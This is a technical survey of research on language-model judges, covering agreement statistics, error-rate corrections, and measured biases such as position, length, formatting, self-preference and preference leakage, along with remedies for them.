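On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which seems to explain only a small part of it. They put chance agreement at about a third, because MT-Bench allows three verdicts (a win for either answer, or a tie). At that rate, a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78.

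The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, since the raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties and the kappa apparently includes them. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to 66% agreement, the rate GPT-4 achieved in Zheng and colleagues' original test when ties counted. RewardBench has no ties, and correcting for chance accounts for most of the gap there.

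The best judges of 2026 match MT-Bench's voters about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023. Judges have still improved, but the improvement is hard to see on MT-Bench because its voters agreed with one another only 63% of the time. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), but they scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, where the labels don't depend on taste.

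Rankings therefore depend heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14), while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. MT-Bench ranks mean little by themselves, because neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average. Llama's low score on JudgeBench is a greater concern for anyone who wants a judge to check hard reasoning.

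Two judges were highly repeatable but had a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about 63% of the time. Rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order won't reveal this bias.

A low position bias isn't enough either, because verdict changes in opposite directions cancel out. Minimax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, yet its verdict changed on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. Some of those changes must be random, because Minimax M2.7 was also the least repeatable judge. Answer length had almost no measurable effect on any of the 21 judges, though Norman and colleagues tested this with only one prompt on one benchmark.

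They recommend that anyone who deploys a judge report kappa alongside raw agreement, test both answer orders, and repeat each run at least three times. The tests should include one benchmark based on preferences and one based on correctness. They would call a judge with repeatability above 0.95 reliable only if its position bias is also below 0.10. That limit is generous, since a judge could favour one position 59% of the time and still pass.

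### When people disagree with one another

A judge's agreement with people is harder to interpret when the people disagree. Suppose 60% of readers prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Two random readers agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a judge that always chooses A agrees with a random reader 60% of the time. The judge exceeds the human agreement rate just by choosing the answer most readers prefer. This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-Bench slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

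*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human ratings of 1,163 code summaries, 400 commit messages (notes in which programmers describe a change) and 124 code samples. Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with the median of the human ratings, then compare that with how well individual people agree with one another. But a median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's rating. To make the comparison fairer, the paper held out each human rater in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others.

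The next table shows how well GPT-4 judged whether a commit message explains the reason for a change. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works with rating scales and more than two raters.

| Messages | Share of messages | GPT-4 with median | People with one another | Held-out person with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
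| All | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six ratings the same | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratings at most 1 point apart | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Ratings 2 or more points apart | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Across all messages, GPT-4 seems to beat people in the usual comparison, 0.75 to 0.69, but scores slightly below the held-out person. On the disputed half, its lead shrinks from 0.24 in the usual comparison to 0.06 against the held-out person, which isn't statistically significant. GPT-4 did worst relative to people on the messages that all six raters scored the same. People score perfectly on those messages by definition, so the researchers also selected messages on which five raters agreed and tested the sixth. The sixth rater scored 0.76 on average, still significantly above GPT-4.

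Selecting items because people disagreed on them can also make a judge look better than it is. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was above 0.4 when it judged how completely a summary described the code, while the human baseline was near zero. He et al. then had a human rater act as the judge and selected disputed summaries by how much the other two raters disagreed. The human "judge" led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, more than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries (0.26 and 0.30). The other two raters did badly because the researchers had selected summaries on which those two disagreed.

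Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out person in all nine comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. On the reasons for a change, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below the older GPT-4's 0.75. He and colleagues had reused prompts that worked well with the older judges, which may have lowered the newer ones' scores.

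The researchers propose a summary score on which random ratings get 0 and a typical human rater gets 1. Items count for more when people agree on them, so the disputed half of the commit messages gets only 17% of the weight. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on this scale. The researchers still recommend that people review the disputed items, because a high overall score can't show which of several defensible ratings is right.

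### How far to trust one verdict

A judge can have high accuracy on average and still be unreliable on a particular comparison. For example, a judge that is right on 90% of comparisons overall could be right on 97.5% of the easy ones, which make up four-fifths of the test, but on only 60% of the hard ones.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk of each verdict by a panel of judges without using any human labels. They calculate three quantities from the probabilities that the judges assign to each verdict:

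- uncertainty ($U$), which is high when the panel as a whole hardly favours either answer;
- mismatch ($C$), which is high when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses would predict;
- sensitivity ($S$), which is high when the probabilities shift after the answers swap places or the rubric changes.

They turn each quantity into a percentile, $z$, by comparing it with other unlabelled items, and combine the percentiles:

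$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\big]^{1/3}$$

Percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 give a risk of 0.79. One extreme percentile can push the risk close to 1 even when the other two are ordinary. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose the same answer and the human voter chose the other. Uncertainty and mismatch were ordinary, but the panel was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, which raised the risk to 0.97.

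| Test | What the panel decides | Judges | Wrong majority verdicts, all items | Wrong majority verdicts, safer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Which answer a person preferred | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | Whether an answer contains a hallucination | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | Which option is correct | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | Which answer follows instructions | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
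| LLMEval² | Which answer is better overall | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% |

The "safer half", the 50% of items with the lowest risk scores, had an average error rate of 14.7% across the five tests, compared with 26.9% for all items. A simpler method, ranking items by the uncertainty of the panel's average probability, achieved most of that reduction, with an error rate of 17.4% in its safer half.

The score ranks verdicts by risk of error but doesn't give the probability that a particular verdict is wrong. It also can't reliably detect a mistake that all the judges share and repeat under every condition. On Chatbot Arena, an "error" is a disagreement with one person's vote, so some verdicts counted as errors may be as defensible as the vote. Ba and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which verdicts people should review first, and they warn against fully automatic decisions when the stakes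 are high.

### Correcting a measured rate

A judge that is unreliable on single answers can still help to estimate a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that contain an error. This requires two facts about the judge, both of which come from a sample that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The answers it flags are a mixture of real faults and false alarms:

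$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

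Suppose a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, and it flags 20% of chatbot C's answers and 15% of chatbot D's as wrong. The corrected error rates are (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 12.5%, for C and (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 6.25%, for D. C is therefore wrong twice as often as D, although the judge flagged it only a third more often. This judge's raw rates are too high whenever the true rate is below 50%, because the correct answers it flags outnumber the wrong answers it misses.

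The labelled sample limits how precise the correction can be. With 100 faulty and 100 sound answers labelled, Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 18% for C and 0% to 12% for D, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, so labelling more sound answers would narrow the intervals most.

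Human labels are expensive, especially from experts. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed to estimate how closely a judge's scores correlate with people's. The method draws 20 random subsets of the answers and measures how well the judge agrees with several other models on each. It then picks the subset where this agreement is closest to its value for the full collection, and people label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection for the same accuracy. It works only if a subset that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

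The correction fails when a judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions in conversation, a judge flagged no defects where human reviewers confirmed 23. With a flagged rate of zero, the formula gives a true rate of zero or less.

The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates in the labelled sample apply to everything it grades. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers had made similar points about scientific papers. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviewers, which the labelled sample did not contain. They call the assumption plausible but untested.

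The correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between the models under comparison. Suppose C and D both have a true error rate of 12.5%, but D's style leads the judge to wrongly flag only 4.3% of its sound answers, instead of 10%. The judge would then flag 20% of C's answers and 15% of D's, as before. The formula would again estimate error rates of 12.5% for C and 6.25% for D, even though the true rates are equal.

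*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such differences in practice. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large showed the same pattern as a judge (0.09 and 0.38), so the shared family of Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 12B doesn't explain it. On maths questions, Gemma 4 31B scored about the same on both models' answers (0.64 and 0.67).

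In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. A small denominator makes this problem worse because any mismatch in the error rates is divided by it. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same rates for both.

PPI++ is another option and performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts with the error rate that people found in a labelled sample of one chatbot's answers, then adjusts it by comparing the share of answers the judge flags in the full set with the share it flags in the sample. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this type become biased when the labelled sample isn't typical of the full set, whereas the 1978 formula remains valid as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A developer can guard against both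 problems by labelling a random sample of each chatbot's test answers, though comparing two chatbots this way takes about twice as many labels.

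## Known biases of prompted judges and what reduces them

A labelled sample shows how often a judge disagrees with people, but not why. To find the reasons, researchers test prompted judges as they test reward models, by changing one feature of an answer without changing its quality. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines twelve biases of prompted judges and uses GPT-4o to make the changes. In one test, an invented book citation is added to the worse of two answers. The citation doesn't make the answer more correct, so a judge that switches to that answer is responding to an appearance of authority.

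### Position

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges from 2024 or earlier for position bias by swapping the order of the answers. The study included over 150,000 evaluations of answers from about 40 models. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose the same answer in both orders 82% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o almost always repeated its verdict when the order stayed the same, so chance doesn't explain its changes. When the judges had to choose the best of three answers, consistency fell from 76% to 68% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

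The favoured position also varied with the task. GPT-4 leaned very slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. A developer therefore can't measure the bias once and apply the same correction to every task.

Position bias grew as the two answers got closer in quality. Part of this pattern comes from how Shi and colleagues measured quality. They used the judges' own win rates and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, so a judge whose verdicts often conflict makes two models look evenly matched. The finding is still plausible, since position should matter less when one answer is clearly better.

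If swapping the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict on more than half of pairs, indecision alone can't explain it. A judge with no position bias that picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ on each call gives conflicting verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found conflicts on 55.4% of pairs across four open judges, and on 78.8% for Gemma 2. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would produce Gemma 2's figure.

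Those four judges date from 2024, and newer ones look better on some tests. Soumik gave five judges from 2024 and 2025 pairs of identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. But that test is easy, because a judge can detect that the answers match and call a tie. When the same judges compared ordinary MT-Bench pairs in both orders, with conflicts recorded as ties, the share of ties rose by 8 to 18 points. The strongest judges can also have position bias. Estimates in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) imply that Claude Opus 4.8 would pick the first of two equally appealing answers about 80% of the time and GPT-5.1 about 72%, though both figures come from very small tests. Norman and colleagues' larger study, however, found almost no position bias in the older Claude Opus 4.6.

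The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. Counting a tie as half a win for each answer is the same as averaging the two verdicts, so a constant bias towards one position cancels out. Some researchers drop the conflicting pairs instead, which exaggerates the differences between models. Suppose chatbot C beats chatbot D in both orders on 40 of 100 prompts, D beats C in both orders on 20, and the verdicts conflict on 40. C's win rate is 60% if the conflicts count as ties and 67% if they are dropped. Researchers should therefore report how they handled conflicts and what share of pairs had them.

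Recording a tie when the two orders give conflicting verdicts suits some purposes better than others. On MT-Bench, where people called 24% of Soumik's sampled pairs ties, judging both orders raised agreement with people for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. When only one answer is right, a tie always counts as wrong. Judging in a single order would get about half of the conflicting pairs right, because one of the two verdicts must be correct. A developer who must choose an answer should send the conflicting pairs to a person or a better judge.

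Judging each pair in both orders can't recover a preference that position bias has overridden. With Gemma 2, nearly four in five pairs become ties, which don't show which answer is better.

### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, Soumik paired 50 answers, averaging 64 words, with versions averaging 178 words that added elaboration but no new facts. Another 50 pairs presented the same content once as plain prose and once with headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw the formatting pairs in both orders. In the table, a score of +1 means a judge always preferred the longer or formatted version, −1 means it always preferred the other, and 0 means it had no overall preference. The last column covers 30 of the formatting pairs, which two people also judged.

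| Judge | Score for longer version | Score for formatted version | Chose formatted version, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | 57% |

Three of the five judges preferred padded answers, but all five could distinguish a complete answer from a truncated one. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

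Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of these judges. The preference for formatted answers was strongest on technical questions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted version of every maths answer but showed no preference in creative writing. Lists and headings may actually help in a technical answer, so the human check matters. The check was small, and one of the two people was Soumik, but the sample size can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 57% and 97%.

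Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. But stripping the formatting removes part of an answer's value when the user asked for a table or when the layout makes a long answer usable.

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, by Yang, Bao and colleagues, reports a much larger length effect. Across eight judges, 31.3% of verdicts went from right to wrong when the researchers cut the correct answer to a bare final number and left about 140 tokens of working in the wrong one. But a judge that hasn't solved the problem has some reason to trust the answer that shows its steps.

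Xu and colleagues controlled quality more tightly by building sets of 30 answers to a factual question from true and false statements. They defined each answer's quality as its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. Half the answers also had authoritative-sounding elaboration that added no content. Five answers in each set were entirely true. Fifteen judges compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers checked how many of the five best answers ranked at the top, both in an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking and after a correction for elaboration. The table shows results for eight of the judges.

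| Judge | Sets of answers | Best five found, ordinary ranking | Best five found, corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

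The bias towards elaborated answers was strong in the cheap judges and absent or negligible in the frontier ones. When two answers had the same content, GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborated version, although it penalised obvious filler. It seems to favour the appearance of substance rather than length itself.

The frontier judges' perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only one to three sets of answers, and in every set the best five were clearly better than the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 100% here, but it markedly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test, where quality was equal. A strong judge may reliably rank a true answer above a false one and still choose between two good answers by length.

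### Why comparisons alone can't reveal a judge's taste

It seems natural to estimate how much a judge likes elaboration from its own verdicts, then subtract that amount. Xu and colleagues prove that the verdicts don't contain the necessary information. They start from the Bradley–Terry model and add two terms:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = (q_A + c\,x_A) - (q_B + c\,x_B) + k$$

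Answer A is the one shown first. An answer's quality is $q$, and $x$ is 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is plain. The judge's bias toward elaborated answers is $c$, and its bias toward the answer shown first is $k$.

Suppose the verdicts show that elaborated answer B appeals to the judge one unit more than plain answer A. B could be one unit better ($c = 0$), equally good ($c = 1$) or one unit worse ($c = 2$), and the predicted verdicts would be the same. Adding more answers doesn't help, because each has its own unknown quality, which can offset any change in $c$. In 48 sets of real verdicts, raising or lowering $c$ made no difference to how well the model fitted, even in the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

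Position bias is different because the judge sees the same two answers in both orders. The quality of each answer stays fixed while its position changes, so we can determine $k$ from the verdicts.

A program that reports a corrected ranking has to assume how length relates to quality, and it usually assumes they are unrelated. It then removes the part of an answer's appeal that correlates with its length. This worked for the cheap judges in the table because the researchers had added elaboration regardless of quality. It failed on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, where longer summaries tended to be better and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction started to do harm when the correlation between elaboration and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on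 the set-up. Style control on leaderboards has more information, since each model's answers vary in length, but it can also remove credit for real quality.

Xu and colleagues supplied the missing information by writing each answer in a plain and an elaborated version and treating the two as equal in quality. When the judge compares them, $q$ cancels, so only $c$ and $k$ can affect the verdict. This design made it possible to estimate $c$ from the data, and more comparisons made the estimate more certain. The method depends on rewriting an answer without making it better or worse, which is easier for a list of facts than for a poem.

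Alternatively, people or a much stronger judge can provide trusted labels for some of the pairs, and the developer applies the correction only if it agrees with those labels at least as well as the ordinary ranking does. With ten or more labels, this check approved no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Even with 40 labels, the check approved only 59% of the corrections in sets where the elaboration was misleading. Getting 40 labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's entire evaluation.

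### Preference for one's own answers

In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026), four language models judged 8,000 blind comparisons of word definitions, which came from five English dictionaries and from the models themselves. The judges chose the first definition 65.7% of the time, and the strongest preference any judge showed for its own definitions was 73.3 percentage points.

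A preference that large isn't chance, but it may not all be bias. A model writes the kind of definition it rates highly, so as a judge it will tend to choose that kind again, and readers might agree with its choice. Measuring self-preference in the strict sense, meaning preference beyond what quality warrants, requires some independent information about quality.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with known answers to test whether judges are right to prefer their own answers. It counts the preference as justified when the judge's answer is objectively better and as harmful when that answer is wrong. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of that preference was justified. They also made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer. Having judges write out a long chain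 of reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful preference.

A judge may favour its own wrong answer without self-preference, because a question hard enough to mislead a model when it writes may also mislead it when it judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability. If the rates were 40% and 35%, only the 5-point difference would count as self-preference.

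For prompts without a known answer, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures answer quality using scores from three other models. It found that the style of an answer and the judge's later training affect self-preference. This method works on any prompt, but it cannot detect a preference that the judge shares with those three models.

Judges also favour answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues had one large judge from each of four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from all four families. No judge rated its own answers. The table gives each family's average support, where 50% means it won half of its comparisons. The simple estimate of this bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families.

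| Family of the answers | Support from related judge | Support from other judges | Simple estimate of bias | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

The simple estimate makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, because every judge liked Qwen's answers and few liked Yi's. The corrected estimate compares different judges on the same answers, and it shows that Qwen and Yi gained equally from being judged by a model from their own family. This pattern persisted when the researchers accounted for which answers two people had preferred, although those two people agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

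Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for answers from related models. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a related model's answer as to each token of other answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because judges may assign higher probability to good text and also rate it higher for its quality.

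### When the judge is related to a competitor's teacher

A judge can favour another company's model if that model was trained on answers from the judge or a related model. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher" model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the student can pick up features the teacher favours, and then score too highly when the teacher or a related model is the judge.

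"Preference Leakage" measures how much a judge favors a student model trained on the judge's own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B were then trained on each set of answers, and the teachers judged the students against one another. The leakage score starts with the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's win rate is 20% above that average. The final score averages this percentage over both teachers.

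For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. For students of Llama and Gemini, it averaged 16.4% and 21.9%. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was only −0.1% and 1.7%, so every large effect involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each rated the other's student as highly as its own.

The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. These results are for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

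| Judge's relation to the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo judging for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The score also depended on the training method, falling to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from. Mixing the teacher's answers with other data reduced the leakage in proportion, but there was no threshold below which it vanished. The leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on subjective questions.

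The bias did not depend on judges recognising their students, because they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify a student's answers. The answers did contain traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained to tell three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing only the wording cut it to 11.2%.

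Li and colleagues also tested remedies on pairs with human labels, using GPT-4 as the judge and models such as Vicuna as its student models. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a student model over a rival than the reverse. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced this gap from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the prompt raised it slightly, to 18.3, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 15.6. Choosing an unrelated judge would be simpler, but most developers don't disclose which models' answers they trained on, so an outsider often can't tell which judges are unrelated.

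### Language

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Each judge chose between a right and a wrong answer. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest for European languages, lower for Asian ones and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than guessing. The gaps were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

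This is a loss of accuracy rather than a preference. To test for a preference, the researchers paired an English answer with one in another language and compared the judge's accuracy when the English answer was right and when the other was right. A judge that scored 80% in the first case and 60% in the second would be choosing English partly because it is English. Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B, which was specially trained as a multilingual judge, usually favoured the other language. In this test, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the answers in only one order, so position bias may affect its result.

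English text is more predictable to judges, so their preference for English answers could be another case of favoring familiar text. In the researchers' detailed analysis of M-Prometheus, predictability explained only part of the preference. The language of an answer still affected the verdict when the difference in predictability was the same.

Comparing answers only within one language removes the judge's preference between languages, but not its lower accuracy in some of them. If a judge is guessing in Yoruba, two chatbots will look equally good in Yoruba whether they are or not. Translating everything into English first might help, but the judge would then also be grading the translation. Developers who publish results by language should check the judge's verdicts against those of speakers of each language.

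### Labels that change the verdict

A judge may also react to information about an answer that is unrelated to its text. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels, such as "written by a human expert" or "written in 1950", to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels and asked again. They tested six judges from 2024 and 2025 on 100 pairs of explanations from an online forum and 100 pairs of short creative texts. They measured the effect as the change in how often a judge picked the first answer after the swap.

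Labels for a text's date and its author's education had large effects. On the explanations, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points towards answers labelled as recent. On the creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points towards work labelled as recent, and Qwen3 235B's by 74 points towards work whose authors were labelled as educated. Judges also preferred text labelled as human-written to text labelled as machine-written, by 6 points for GPT-4o on the explanations and 45 points for Gemma 3 27B on the creative texts. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction.

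Some of these shifts are defensible. An explanation from 1950 could well be out of date, and a judge that can't check the facts may reasonably allow for that. But this reasoning doesn't justify a shift in how it judges a short story.

The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels, so someone checking the explanations for bias would have missed most of it. GPT-4o never cited the date and cited the author's education in at most 2.5% of its explanations. The exceptions were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on the factual questions, where they mentioned education 76% and 58% of the time. On the creative texts, their rates fell to 13% and 6.5%, although the labels still changed many verdicts.

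One remedy is to remove names, dates and sources before judging, including the names of the competing models, but this leaves cues inside the answers, such as a chatbot introducing itself or citing a book. The instructions can contain cues too. When Yang and colleagues told judges that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, 12.5% of verdicts changed from right to wrong. People can also exploit such weaknesses by writing text to get a favorable verdict rather than to help the reader.

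### How much the remedies help

Soumik's comparison of grading procedures is useful because it tested each one with the same judges and pairs. "Reasoning first" requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. "Combined" adds a five-part rubric to that analysis and judges each pair in both orders. The figures are agreement with human labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, reasoning first | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning first | LLMBar, combined |
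|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict never lowered agreement, so it is a sensible default for an untested judge. The combined procedure did best on MT-Bench for most judges but often did worse on LLMBar, largely because it records conflicts as ties. A rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by no more than 2.2 points. With 400 pairs, the MT-Bench test can't reliably detect differences below about 4 points. Only the gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained statistically significant after Soumik corrected for the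 number of comparisons.

Part of Claude's improvement may come from calling fewer ties. It called 24% of MT-Bench pairs ties with the plain prompt, but only 4% when it reasoned first. On LLMBar, where a tie is never right, this change alone would raise its score.

Reasoning first improved agreement but didn't reduce every bias. It lowered Claude's formatting score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. However, GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and none of the five judges became less inclined to choose the longer answer. Each length score comes from 50 pairs, so the smaller changes could be noise. Still, a developer who adds a reasoning step to reduce formatting bias should retest for length bias.

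Yang and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and add a second model that checks its verdicts for bias. If this detector finds any, it explains the problem and the judge judges again. With an 8-billion-parameter detector, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2% on the length test and from 51.8% to 58.8% when the prompt contained a false majority opinion. The gain on length was large partly because the short answer was always right in that test. To check that the detector hadn't just learned to favour short answers, the researchers reversed the pattern. A version trained only on yes-or-no labels failed, while the version trained to explain its reasoning still worked. Both were trained and tested on the same four kinds of bias, so a developer can't assume that the detector would detect a different one.

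### Panels whose members share a bias

When the judges on a panel share a bias, voting can make it worse. On the 30 formatting pairs that people also judged, Soumik's five judges chose the formatted version 79% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the two people. If the judges' choices varied independently, a majority of the five would choose it about 95% of the time. Averaging the judges' scores avoids this amplification but keeps their average bias. For these pairs, GPT-4o alone would be a better choice than the whole panel.

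*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports another shared bias, from a test where judges and people rated the same samples of models' behaviour. The judges' ratings tended to match how the models described themselves, while the human ratings didn't. Adding judges or swapping the order doesn't remove this kind of bias.

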